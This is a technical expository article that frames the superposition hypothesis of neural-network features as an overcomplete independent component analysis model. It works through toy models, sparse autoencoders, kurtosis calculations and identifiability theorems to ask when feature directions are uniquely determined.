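# The superposition hypothesis as an overcomplete linear ICA model: what it implies about a canonical set of features

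## Features in superposition and independent component analysis

According to the superposition hypothesis, a layer of a neural network can represent more properties of its input than it has dimensions, because each property has its own direction and these directions need not be perpendicular. Independent component analysis (ICA) is a statistical method from signal processing that recovers hidden signals from recordings of their sums. Both treat an observed vector as a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a hidden quantity. For ICA, statisticians have proved theorems about when the observed data allow only one answer for the fixed vectors. These theorems matter for interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute, because much of this research assumes that a network has one correct list of features.

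### Features, neurons and superposition

For each input, a layer of a neural network computes a list of d numbers, called the activation vector h. This vector is a point in d-dimensional space. In large language models, d is typically in the thousands.

A feature is a property of the input whose value the activation vector presumably encodes, such as whether a passage is in French or whether part of an image contains a curve. The term is hard to define more precisely. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*, the paper that gave the hypothesis its present form. The first, any function of the input, is too broad. The second, any concept that humans understand, excludes cases such as a chemical structure that a protein-folding model might discover before any chemist does. They provisionally chose the third, a property to which a sufficiently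 large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, but conceded that it is slightly circular.

In discussing the loosest of these definitions, *Toy Models of Superposition* notes that "cat" and "car" seem like two features, whereas "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" seem like mixtures of features. Each pair can be calculated from the other, so both carry the same information, and something other than information has to single out one pair as the right one.

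The hypothesis also assumes that features correspond to directions. Each feature i has a feature direction aᵢ, a fixed vector, and when the feature takes the value sᵢ it contributes sᵢaᵢ to the activation vector:

h = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + s₃a₃ + …

The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, which are vectors that stand for words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", as one would expect if gender and royalty each had a direction. Only the step from feature values to activation vector is linear, and a feature's value may depend on the input in a complicated way.

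Researchers call a coordinate of h a neuron, at least in layers where the network applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately. Some neurons seem to represent one feature each, so that the feature's direction lies along a single coordinate. For example, the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, contain neurons that detect curves. Many other neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated properties, and Elhage and colleagues found that single-feature neurons are rare in large language models.

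Neurons can be polysemantic even when a network stores no more features than it has neurons. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two features stored along the two axes of a plane. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, although the directions are still perpendicular and the plane still holds only two features. Superposition is a different explanation. A d-dimensional space has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with d. If feature directions can overlap slightly, a network can therefore store far more features than it has neurons, and most neurons will then respond to many of them.

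Features with overlapping directions interfere with each other. If three features have directions of length one in a plane, at 120 degrees to each other, and only one is active, with value 1, a measurement along either of the other two directions gives −1/2 where the true value is 0. When features are never negative, a network can remove this error by setting negative readings to zero, as the activation function ReLU does. But if all three features are active at equal strength, their vectors sum to zero, which is also the activation vector for an input with no active features. Superposition is therefore useful when features are sparse, meaning that each is zero on most inputs, and interfering features are rarely active together.

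Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to store five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When the features were zero 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The experiment shows that superposition occurs in at least some neural networks, but Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this generalizes to networks in ordinary use.

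### Sparse autoencoders and the idea of a canonical feature basis

Unlike in the artificial case, where the experimenter chose the features, nobody knows the features of a trained language model or their directions in advance. The most common tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the language model's activation vectors. An SAE first turns an activation vector h into a longer list of numbers, the code z = σ(Uh + b), where σ keeps the entries non-negative and most of them at zero. It then reconstructs the vector as ĥ = Dz + c. The columns of D form the dictionary, a set of candidate feature directions, and D, U, b and c are all learned. Training minimizes the squared error between h and ĥ while either penalizing codes with many nonzero entries or limiting how many a code can have. A person or another language model then inspects the inputs on which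 each entry is active and labels it. The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, and the procedure does not determine how many features the network has.

Such a list could be a discovery about the network or only a convenient summary of its activations. To tell these apart, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique (it has no equally good variant), complete (it leaves out no necessary feature) and atomic (none of its members divides into smaller ones). A canonical feature basis is a set of features that meets this standard. The word "basis" is used loosely here, because in linear algebra a basis of a d-dimensional space has exactly d members, and a d-dimensional layer in superposition has more than d features.

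The entries in a sparse dictionary are not necessarily atomic. For example, a network might represent three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries describes each coloured shape using two of them, such as "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine entries, one for each combination, describes each with a single active entry. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the larger dictionary, even though "blue square" combines a colour and a shape.

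Much practical work assumes that dictionary entries correspond to something in the network. Researchers rely on this assumption when they label an entry "deception", or when they steer a model by adding a multiple of a feature direction to its activation vector to change its behaviour. The assumption matters most for safety monitoring. Suppose a developer watches one dictionary entry for signs of deception, but a second SAE, trained on the same activations from different random starting values, has no such entry. The developer then cannot tell whether the monitor tracks a property of the network or an accident of the first training run.

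Experiments with SAEs give mixed evidence on whether a canonical set of features exists. Leask and colleagues decomposed the dictionary directions of one SAE with a second SAE, and found that an entry for Einstein split into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, found more stability in two large text-embedding models than earlier reports suggested. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 entries had a match in every larger dictionary they trained, up to 131,072 entries. But both results concern the output of one estimation method, which could give varying answers even if a unique answer exists, or give the same answer every time only because its training objective favours it. ICA theory addresses the separate question of whether an unlimited supply of activation vectors would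 be enough to determine the features.

### Two speakers and two microphones

Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, introduce the method with two people who speak at the same time in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices, with weights that depend on the distances:

x₁ = a₁₁s₁ + a₁₂s₂
x₂ = a₂₁s₁ + a₂₂s₂

In matrix notation this is x = As. The hidden signals s₁ and s₂ are the sources, and A is the mixing matrix. Its first column lists how loudly the first speaker comes through in each microphone, so a column of A has the same role as a feature direction in a network. If A were known, solving two linear equations would recover the voices. But A is unknown too, and any invertible guess for A turns the recordings into some pair of signals.

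Assuming that the sources are statistically independent helps solve the problem. Independence means that the value of one source gives no information about the value of the other. Formally, their joint probability density is the product of their separate densities. For example, if each source takes values spread evenly over an interval, the points (s₁, s₂) fill a square. Mixing them with a matrix whose columns are (2, 2) and (3, 1) turns the square into a parallelogram whose edges run along those two columns, so a scatter plot of the recordings reveals A. This method of reading the edges works only for evenly spread sources, but other distributions also carry information about the mixing.

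Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, defined ICA as the search for a linear transformation that makes the components of a random vector as independent as possible. Comon contrasted it with principal component analysis (PCA), which imposes independence only up to second order, meaning that it removes correlations. PCA always returns perpendicular directions, so it cannot recover feature directions that overlap.

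### Identifiability

A statistical model is identifiable if different parameter values always produce different distributions of the observed data. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) illustrates this with coin tosses. If the parameter is the probability of heads, enough tosses determine it. But if a computer produces each toss by drawing a number from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads when the number is not negative, the probability of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 then gives the same distribution of tosses as a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 4, and no amount of data can distinguish them. Identifiability is a property of the model and does not depend on the estimation method.

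Under a strict reading of the definition, ICA is not identifiable, because the scale and order of the sources always remain ambiguous. Doubling a column of A and halving its source leaves the recordings unchanged, since aᵢsᵢ = (2aᵢ)(sᵢ/2), and so does multiplying both by −1. The sources can also be numbered in any way, because the order of terms in a sum doesn't matter. Researchers usually fix the scale by convention, giving every source a variance of one, and call ICA identifiable if the data determine A up to the order, scale and sign of its columns. These ambiguities are harmless for neural networks, because a list of features can be canonical without a preferred numbering or unit of measurement.

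### The Gaussian exception

According to *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026), the classical theory establishes that, under suitable assumptions, order and scale are the only ambiguities, except when the sources are Gaussian.

Take two independent Gaussian sources with mean zero and variance one. Their joint density is (1/2π) exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance of the point (s₁, s₂) from the origin. The cloud of points is perfectly round, and rotating it by any angle leaves it as it was. Consider the rotation by 45 degrees, up to a choice of sign, that replaces the sources with

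u₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and u₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2.

Both u₁ and u₂ have variance one, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so u₁ and u₂ meet every requirement that s₁ and s₂ did. Someone who sees only the recordings cannot tell which pair was the original, and the same is true for a rotation by any other angle. If the values of "cat" and "car" had this distribution, "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" would be equally legitimate features.

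If each source is instead +1 or −1 with equal probability, the same formulas make u₁ zero exactly when u₂ is not. The sum and difference are still uncorrelated, but each carries a great deal of information about the other, so the independence requirement rules them out as sources.

Cumulants make this contrast measurable. They are a series of statistics that describe the shape of a distribution. The first is the mean, the second is the variance, the third reflects lopsidedness, and the fourth is the kurtosis, which for a variable with mean zero is

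kurt(s) = E[s⁴] − 3(E[s²])²,

where E stands for the average. Two properties make cumulants useful for ICA. The cumulant of a sum of independent variables is the sum of their cumulants, and for a Gaussian variable every cumulant above the second is zero. Multiplying a variable by a number c multiplies its kurtosis by c⁴.

For the ±1 sources the kurtosis is 1 − 3 = −2. A rotation by an angle θ yields a mixture with weights cos θ and sin θ, whose kurtosis is −2(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ). This equals −2 when the mixture is one of the original sources and rises to −1 at 45 degrees, so the true directions are those at which the kurtosis is farthest from zero. For Gaussian sources the kurtosis is zero at every angle, so it can't identify the true directions. Hyvärinen and Oja base their account of ICA estimation on the same observation, that sums of independent variables tend to be closer to Gaussian than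 the variables themselves. Sparse signals are a favourable case because their kurtosis can be far from zero. A signal that is zero 99% of the time and otherwise +1 or −1 with equal probability has a kurtosis of 97 after rescaling to variance one. A few non-Gaussian distributions also have zero kurtosis, and for these the method has to use other properties of the distribution.

Comon's theorem of 1994 covers the case where there are as many observations as sources. If A is an invertible square matrix and the sources are independent, A is identifiable up to the order and scale of its columns if and only if at most one source is Gaussian. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) notes that the theorem rephrases a 1950s result of Georges Darmois and Viktor Skitovich. They showed that if two weighted sums of the same independent variables are independent of each other, every variable that appears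 in both sums is Gaussian. To apply this to ICA, suppose that another set of independent sources explains the observations equally well. Because A is invertible, each of these other sources is a weighted sum of the true ones. No non-Gaussian source can appear in two of these sums. A single Gaussian source cannot either, because it would be the only source the two sums share and would make them correlated. Each of the other sources is therefore a true source, rescaled and perhaps renumbered.

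The second step of the argument requires A to have an inverse. A layer in superposition has more features than coordinates, so A has more columns than rows and no inverse. An alternative set of features therefore no longer has to consist of weighted sums of the true ones. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (2024) extends Comon's theorem to such matrices, under conditions on the directions of their columns.

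## The superposition hypothesis written as a generative model

The identifiability theorem for overcomplete ICA concerns random vectors of the form As, where the entries of s are independent. To apply it to a neural network, we have to write the superposition hypothesis in the same form, by stating how feature values vary and how they combine into an activation vector. The toy model in which Elhage and colleagues found the pentagon already has nearly this form.

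### The toy model

The model starts from a vector x with n entries. Elhage and colleagues think of x as the activations of an imagined larger network with one neuron per feature, so that xᵢ is the value of feature i. They set each xᵢ to zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise draw it uniformly between 0 and 1. In the basic version, the entries are independent and all have the same S.

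A matrix W with m rows and n columns, where m is smaller than n, compresses this vector, and a second step tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column Wᵢ is the direction that stores feature i. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged, and b is a list of learned offsets. The entry of WᵀW in row i and column j is the dot product Wᵢ·Wⱼ, which is zero when the two directions are perpendicular and otherwise measures their interference. Training adjusts W and b to minimize the loss

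L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The importance Iᵢ sets how heavily the loss weights an error in feature i. In one experiment, n is 20, m is 5 and Iᵢ is 0.7ⁱ, so each feature is weighted 30% less than the one before it.

Whether superposition appears depends on the ReLU. Without it, the loss behaves roughly like

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

where ‖Wᵢ‖ is the length of Wᵢ. The first sum shrinks as more features get a direction of length one. The second grows whenever two directions overlap, and it grows fast enough that storing more than m features is never worthwhile. With the ReLU, an input whose only active feature is xᵢ = 1 causes an error of Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)² in feature j. If the dot product is negative and bⱼ is zero, this error vanishes, and a negative bⱼ can cancel a small positive overlap as well. Inputs with at most one active feature dominate the loss as S approaches 1.

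### Translation into ICA

Suppose training has finished and an observer sees many vectors h, but neither x nor W. The observer is like someone who has microphone recordings but knows nothing about the speakers or the room.

| Toy model | ICA |
|---|---|
| Feature vector x, with n entries | Source vector s, with J entries |
| Compression matrix W, m by n | Mixing matrix A, d by J |
| Column Wᵢ | Feature direction aᵢ |
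| Compressed vector h | Observed vector h |
| More features than dimensions (n > m) | Overcomplete mixing (J > d) |
| Each xᵢ is zero with probability S, otherwise uniform | Each sᵢ may have its own distribution, with limits on Gaussian ones |
| Independent entries of x | Independent sources |
| Importance Iᵢ | No counterpart |
| Decoder ReLU(Wᵀh + b) | No counterpart |
| Training that chooses W | No counterpart: A is fixed and unknown |

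The distribution of h depends only on W and the distribution of x. The importance weights, the decoder and the training procedure affect h only through W, so we don't need to know why training produced a particular W to ask whether the activations determine it.

Translating the toy model into ICA loses some information. If a feature is so unimportant that training shrinks its column to zero, it does not affect h, so J counts only the features that the network stores. The length of a column is meaningful in the toy model, where it is close to one for a stored feature, but in ICA it is set by convention. Toy features are never negative, which removes the sign ambiguity by allowing only one sign for each direction.

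ICA also does not require that the feature values be recoverable from h, so a mixture can be an ICA model without meeting the definition of superposition in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026). Under that definition, a set of features is superposed if each feature's direction overlaps with another's and some decoder recovers every feature's value to within a chosen tolerance.

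ICA, however, makes a stronger claim about the activations as a whole. Once the feature directions span the space, every vector is a weighted sum of them, so requiring activations to be such sums excludes very little. Independence restricts how the weights vary together across inputs, and some distributions of h are incompatible with it. For example, suppose that h is uniformly distributed on a circle in a plane. Under independence, each value of one source can occur with any combination of values of the others. If a source can take two values, the sum of the remaining terms must therefore lie on two shifted copies of the circle. These cross in at most two points, so the sum has at most two possible values. Applying the argument to each source in turn leaves h with only finitely many possible positions, so no finite number of independent sources can produce the uniform distribution on the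 circle by linear mixing.

### How far the features are from Gaussian

Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is active. Because the k-th power of a uniform variable between 0 and 1 averages 1/(k + 1), a toy feature has E[xᵢᵏ] = p/(k + 1). Its first four moments are p/2, p/3, p/4 and p/5. Subtracting the mean gives

variance = p/3 − p²/4
fourth central moment = p/5 − p²/2 + p³/2 − 3p⁴/16

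For p = 0.01, the variance is about 0.003308 and the fourth central moment is about 0.0019505. The excess kurtosis is the fourth central moment divided by the squared variance, minus 3. This matches the earlier definition of kurtosis when the variable is standardized to mean zero and variance one. Here it is 178.2 − 3, or about 175, compared with 0 for a Gaussian.

For rare features the excess kurtosis is roughly 1.8/p, so it falls as features become more common. It is 13.3 at p = 0.1, passes through zero near p = 0.41, and reaches −1.2 at p = 1, where the feature is uniform. The feature is still not Gaussian near p = 0.41, since its third cumulant, p(1 − p)²/4, is positive. No feature that is exactly zero on some fraction of inputs can be Gaussian, because a Gaussian variable has probability zero of taking any particular value. This doesn't depend on the active values being uniform, a choice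 that Elhage and colleagues call arbitrary, and they suggest that an exponential distribution would be just as natural. With exponentially distributed active values and p = 0.01, the excess kurtosis rises to about 597.

Kurtosis also affects whether a network uses superposition at all, at least in a model that Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, solved exactly. Their network has to compute the sum Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i, using fewer neurons than features. Each neuron squares its input. For independent features with mean zero and variance one, the expected loss is

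(k − 1) Σᵢ(‖Wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where k = E[xᵢ⁴] is the kurtosis before subtracting 3. A larger k makes it more costly to represent a feature with the wrong strength, while the cost of overlap stays the same. If k is at most 3, the best solution gives each feature either a whole dimension or nothing. Above 3, features of intermediate importance share dimensions. For toy features with p = 0.01, centred and rescaled, k is 178.2, and the formula of Scherlis and colleagues then drops a feature only if its importance is less than about 1/89 of the level that earns a whole dimension. So in this model, features share dimensions only when their distribution has heavier tails than a Gaussian, and such features also satisfy ICA's condition on the sources.

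In a trained network, researchers can measure the kurtosis of h along a chosen direction, but not the kurtosis of the features. The projection of h onto that direction mixes many features, so its distribution is closer to Gaussian than that of a single feature. Each toy feature has an excess kurtosis of 175, but by the addition rule for cumulants, an equally weighted sum of 1,000 independent ones has an excess kurtosis of 0.175.

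*ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) reports such measurements for GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B, using a million token positions per model and scaling every activation vector to length one. Excess kurtosis was close to zero along random directions, higher along the dictionary directions of publicly released SAEs, and higher still along the directions found by ordinary ICA, which can return at most d of them. Among the ICA components described in detail, one that responds to the word "after" has an excess kurtosis of 298, and one that responds to repeated section headers has 23.

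We would expect this pattern if sparse features were mixed linearly, but it is weak evidence for the full ICA model because random projections of high-dimensional data look nearly Gaussian under many other models too. It is also unsurprising that ICA found non-Gaussian directions, since it searches for them. The SAE result is more informative because SAE training does not target kurtosis directly, although it does favour rarely active entries. None of these measurements tests whether the features are independent.

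### Three problems with the same equation

The equation h = As appears in three different problems, and results about one of them do not automatically carry over to the others.

| Problem | Mixing matrix A | Assumption about s | What to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed sensing | Known | Few non-zero entries | s, for each h |
| Sparse dictionary learning | Unknown | Few non-zero entries | A and the codes |
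| ICA | Unknown | Independent entries | A, and s where possible |

In the earlier example, the three directions at 120 degrees to each other sum to zero, so adding the same number to all three feature values leaves h unchanged. The values (1, 0, 0), (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (0, −1, −1) all produce the same activation vector. In compressed sensing, A is known and the task is to choose among these solutions. Here the sparsest is (1, 0, 0), the only one with a single non-zero entry. In general, if at most k of J features are active, on the order of k log(J/k) dimensions are enough to recover the feature values for a suitable A.

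Research on superposition often appeals to compressed sensing. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a report on SAEs trained on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, describes superposition as arguably the result of taking compressed sensing and related mathematics seriously for neural representations. The connection explains how a later layer could use superposed features, since training has adapted its weights to A. A researcher inspecting the network does not have A. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) calls the assumption of a known matrix unrealistic for this reason and turns to dictionary learning. Shi and colleagues also treat reading values through a known matrix and identifying an unknown one as separate problems.

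Dictionary learning estimates A and the codes together, usually by minimizing

Σ ‖h − As‖² + λ Σᵢ|sᵢ|

over many activation vectors, with the columns of A held at a fixed length. The number λ sets the strength of the preference for sparse codes. If at most one of the three features is ever active, the activation vectors lie on three rays from the origin, and the rays reveal the directions. An SAE is a fast approximation to this method that computes each code with a single layer instead of searching for the best one.

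ICA replaces sparsity with independence, and neither implies the other. Suppose that exactly one of the three features is active on every input. The codes are as sparse as possible and the rays are easy to see, but the features are dependent, because when one is active the others cannot be. Now suppose that the three features are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, with no extra probability of being zero. The rays disappear and no code is sparse, yet the sources still meet the conditions of ICA. The toy model of Elhage and colleagues satisfies independence exactly but has no upper limit on the number of active features. In a version with 400 features and p = 0.01, four are active on average, and ten or more are active on slightly less than 1% of inputs.

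Recent theoretical papers use the same equation but make different assumptions about s. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assume that the features are independent, that all have the same distribution, and that each is zero with probability S and positive otherwise. They drop the assumption that the distribution is uniform. They use this combination of sparsity and independence to study when an SAE recovers the true features. ICA does not need the features to have the same distribution.

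*Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) assumes much less. It considers two networks that store the same features with different matrices, and shows that standard measures of similarity between the networks depend on those matrices as well as on the features. The derivation only requires the features to be uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance one. The covariance matrix of h is then AAᵀ, which does not determine A. For any rotation Q of the J-dimensional space of sources, the matrix AQ gives the same covariance, since AQQᵀAᵀ = AAᵀ. To recover feature values, the paper also assumes, as in compressed sensing, that the features are sparse and that A approximately preserves distances between sparse vectors. It still does not assume independence, so its results do not presuppose an ICA model.

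### What a source is in a trained network

One objection to applying the toy model to a trained network is that nobody drew the network's feature values beforehand. In the toy model, the experimenter draws x first and computes h from it, so it is clear what the sources are. A language model computes h from text, and any features are unknown functions of that text. Klindt and colleagues, who explicitly equate features with the sources of ICA, concede that assuming a generative process is "somewhat controversial" and compare it to positing an ideal Platonic reality. They say it is much more widely accepted that features can be extracted from data, and argue that their theory works under either view.

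The weaker view is enough for ICA. Prieto and colleagues define a feature as a function ρᵢ that assigns a number to each input, for example 1 if the text is in French and 0 otherwise. If an input is picked at random from a body of text, sᵢ = ρᵢ(input) is a random variable. Calling the features sources means that h is a fixed linear combination of these functions and that their values are independent of one another when the input is picked this way. The theorem about A depends only on the distribution of h, so it applies whether or not the writer of the text chose the feature values.

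This reading gives a reason to prefer "cat" and "car" to their sum and difference, if only the original pair is independent. Independence as a criterion does not require that humans understand the features, and it avoids the circularity of defining them as neurons in a hypothetical larger network.

But it also makes the features depend on the choice of texts. Suppose that the values of "cat" and "car" are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, so that the pairs of values fill a square. If we keep only the texts for which |cat| + |car| is at most 1, the remaining pairs fill a smaller square whose sides are parallel to the sum and difference directions. On these texts, "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" are independent, while "cat" and "car" are not. ICA would therefore return "cat" and "car" from the full collection but their sum and difference from the selection, although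 the network and its response to each text are the same. Any uniqueness result therefore applies to a network together with a distribution of inputs.

Uniqueness also doesn't show that the network uses the features. ICA depends only on the distribution of h, not on what later layers do with it. A set of independent sources could be the only one that fits the activations, while the next layer reads out some combination of them. Shi and colleagues therefore distinguish identifying a direction from showing that the network relies on it, which requires an intervention, such as removing the feature and measuring how the output changes.

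### The argument for unique directions

With features understood as functions of a random input, the case for a unique set of directions can be put as an argument with four premises:

1. Linear mixing: for every input, h = As exactly, with the same matrix A and a finite number of features.
2. Independence: over the chosen distribution of inputs, the features are statistically independent.
3. Non-Gaussianity: none of the features has a Gaussian distribution.
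4. Distinct directions: no two columns of A are collinear, and none is zero.

Therefore, any other set of features that satisfies these premises and gives the same distribution of h has the same directions, up to order and scale.

The argument does not assume sparsity. Sparsity helps indirectly, because a feature that is often exactly zero cannot be Gaussian, but the argument would work equally well for features that are always active. The argument also does not require the overlaps between directions to be small, so two directions one degree apart count as distinct.

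The toy model satisfies the first three premises by construction. The fourth depends on the W that training produces and sometimes fails, because trained toy models often store two features in exactly opposite directions. None of the premises is guaranteed in a trained language model. Linear mixing is a hypothesis about the network, and independence is one about both the network and the text. Non-Gaussianity is the most plausible of the four, provided that features are zero on many inputs.

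The conclusion applies only to the directions, not to the values of the features on a particular input. In the example with three directions at 120 degrees, even if A is known exactly, each h is consistent with a line of possible feature values. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* notes that when there are more sources than observations, the mixing matrix may still be recoverable even though the sources are not. Recovering the values requires another assumption, such as a limit on how many features are active at once.

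Finding the directions in practice requires more than this argument provides. The argument assumes that the distribution of h is known exactly, whereas a researcher has a finite sample of activation vectors and an algorithm that may settle on a poor solution. It also requires its premises to hold exactly, while the features of a real network might be only approximately independent or approximately linear. A practical guarantee would have to show that small violations of the premises lead to only small errors in the estimated directions.

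## When the feature directions are uniquely determined

Suppose that h = As, where the sources in s are independent, none is constant or Gaussian, and A has no zero columns. Then A is identifiable if and only if no two of its columns are collinear, however many sources there are. This is the main theorem on mixtures with more sources than dimensions.

Jan Eriksson and Visa Koivunen published this theorem in 2004. Eriksson's doctoral thesis, *Contributions to Theory and Algorithms of Independent Component Analysis and Signal Separation* (2004), restates it and discusses its consequences. The underlying mathematics comes from a 1973 monograph by Kagan, Linnik and Rao on the properties that uniquely identify particular probability distributions.

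Collinear columns are a problem because their sources can be combined into one without changing h. If a₂ = ca₁ for some number c, then s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ = (s₁ + cs₂)a₁, which is the contribution of a single source s₁ + cs₂ along a₁.

Comon's theorem needs at least as many observed variables as sources, but the converse here needs only two for any number of sources, which Eriksson calls "rather striking". If a layer with two neurons stored a million independent non-Gaussian features, no two of them along the same line, the distribution of its activation vectors would determine all million directions.

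### Directions, distributions and values

Knowing the directions does not mean knowing everything about the sources. Eriksson distinguishes three properties that an ICA model can have:

| Property | What the distribution of h determines | When it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiability | The directions, up to order and scale | No Gaussian sources and no collinear columns |
| Uniqueness | The directions and the distribution of each source, up to shift and scale | Under further conditions on the sources or on A |
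| Separability | A matrix W that recovers the sources from h | Linearly independent columns and at most one Gaussian source |

Separability is impossible in superposition, where J is greater than d, because no linear readout W can recover all the features. The J entries of Wh would have to be the J sources, up to scaling and order, which requires W to have rank J. But W has only d columns, so its rank is at most d.

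Uniqueness can fail even when the directions are identifiable. Eriksson and Koivunen, in *Complex Random Vectors and ICA Models*, give an example with four sources in two dimensions. Let the directions be (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1), let s₁ to s₄ be independent and non-Gaussian, and let g₁ and g₂ be independent Gaussian variables with variance one. Consider the vector

h = (s₁ + s₃ + s₄ + g₁ + g₂, s₂ + s₃ − s₄ + g₁ − g₂)

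The four sources could be s₁, s₂, s₃ + g₁ and s₄ + g₂. They could equally be s₁ + g₁ + g₂, s₂ + g₁ − g₂, s₃ and s₄, because g₁ + g₂ and g₁ − g₂ are uncorrelated Gaussian variables and hence independent. Both descriptions use the same four directions but differ in which sources have a Gaussian part. For instance, if s₃ takes only the values 0 and 1, we cannot tell from the data whether the third feature is exactly on-off or has Gaussian noise added.

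This ambiguity does not arise for features like those in the toy model. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* proves that a variable bounded on at least one side cannot contain an independent Gaussian part, because adding independent Gaussian noise to any variable makes arbitrarily large positive and negative values possible. A feature that is never negative therefore has no Gaussian part that could be moved to another feature.

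### Why only one set of directions fits

The proof uses the characteristic function of a random variable x,

φ(t) = E[exp(itx)]

where i is the imaginary unit, so the sources have the index j in what follows. The characteristic function always exists, even for variables without a finite variance, and it determines the distribution completely. When independent variables are added, their characteristic functions multiply, so the logarithms add. Let ψ(t) = log φ(t), which is well defined near t = 0 because φ(0) = 1. For a Gaussian variable with mean μ and variance σ², ψ(t) = iμt − σ²t²/2, a polynomial of degree two.

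The characteristic function of the vector h takes a vector u as its argument, and is the average of exp(iu·h). Since u·h = s₁(a₁·u) + … + s_J(a_J·u), independence gives

ψ_h(u) = ψ₁(a₁·u) + ψ₂(a₂·u) + … + ψ_J(a_J·u)

for u near zero, where ψⱼ belongs to source j. So ψ_h is a sum of functions of one variable, one for each direction. The term for aⱼ does not change when u moves perpendicular to aⱼ.

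Now suppose that a second model, h = Br, has the same distribution. Let its columns be b₁, b₂ and so on, with no two collinear, and let ρₖ be the log characteristic function of source rₖ. The two sums must agree:

ψ₁(a₁·u) + … + ψ_J(a_J·u) = ρ₁(b₁·u) + … + ρ_K(b_K·u)

Suppose also that a₁ is not collinear with any column of B. The following steps show that s₁ must then be Gaussian.

1. Choose a small vector v that is perpendicular to b₁ but not to a₁. Such a vector exists because a₁ and b₁ are not collinear.
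2. Write the equation with u + v in place of u, and subtract the original equation. The b₁ term cancels. The a₁ term becomes ψ₁(t + c) − ψ₁(t), where t = a₁·u and c = a₁·v is not zero. The other terms also become differences, but each still depends on u through a single direction.
3. Repeat this for every other direction in A and B. At the end only the a₁ term is left, and a repeated difference of ψ₁ equals zero for all sufficiently small shifts.
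4. A continuous function whose n-th differences all vanish is a polynomial of degree less than n. For example, the first differences of a straight line are constant and its second differences are zero. So ψ₁ is a polynomial near zero.
5. By a theorem that Józef Marcinkiewicz published in 1939, a variable whose log characteristic function is a polynomial near zero is either Gaussian or constant. So s₁ is Gaussian.

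Since the theorem assumes that no source is Gaussian, every column of A must be collinear with a column of B. Exchanging the two models shows that every column of B must also be collinear with a column of A. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* gives a full proof along these lines, and Eriksson and Koivunen extend it to complex-valued sources.

The following identity shows why polynomials are the exception:

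(u₁ + u₂)² + (u₁ − u₂)² = 2u₁² + 2u₂²

The left side is a sum of squares along the two diagonals, and the right side is one along the two axes. The log characteristic function of a mean-zero Gaussian is a multiple of t², so this identity explains why two Gaussian features "cat" and "car" could be exchanged for their sum and difference. Similar identities exist for higher powers, but by Marcinkiewicz's theorem no random variable has a log characteristic function that is a polynomial of degree three or more.

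When a column of A matches a column of B, the argument shows only that the log characteristic functions of the two sources, after rescaling, differ by a polynomial. In the example with four sources, this polynomial is the quadratic contributed by g₁ and g₂. Eriksson lists several conditions under which the distributions must also agree. One is that no source's characteristic function reaches zero and the matrices aⱼaⱼᵀ are linearly independent. Here aaᵀ is the d-by-d matrix whose entry in row p and column q is the product of entries p and q of a.

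Many sparse features would satisfy this condition. If a feature is active with probability p, its characteristic function is (1 − p) + pφ*(t), where φ* is the characteristic function of its values when active. Since |φ*(t)| ≤ 1, the absolute value of the sum is at least 1 − 2p, which is positive if the feature is active on fewer than half of the inputs. For typical directions, the matrices aⱼaⱼᵀ are linearly independent if there are at most d(d + 1)/2 features, because that is the dimension of the space containing the matrices. For GPT-2 Small, which has width d = 768, the limit is 295,296 features.

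Characteristic functions that can reach zero may agree near t = 0 without agreeing everywhere. Eriksson gives an example with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), in which the characteristic functions of s₁ and s₂ are zero whenever |t| is greater than 1. The characteristic function of s₃ then affects the distribution of h only for t between −2 and 2. A continuous distribution and one with only evenly spaced values can have characteristic functions that agree on that interval, so using either for s₃ gives the same distribution of h.

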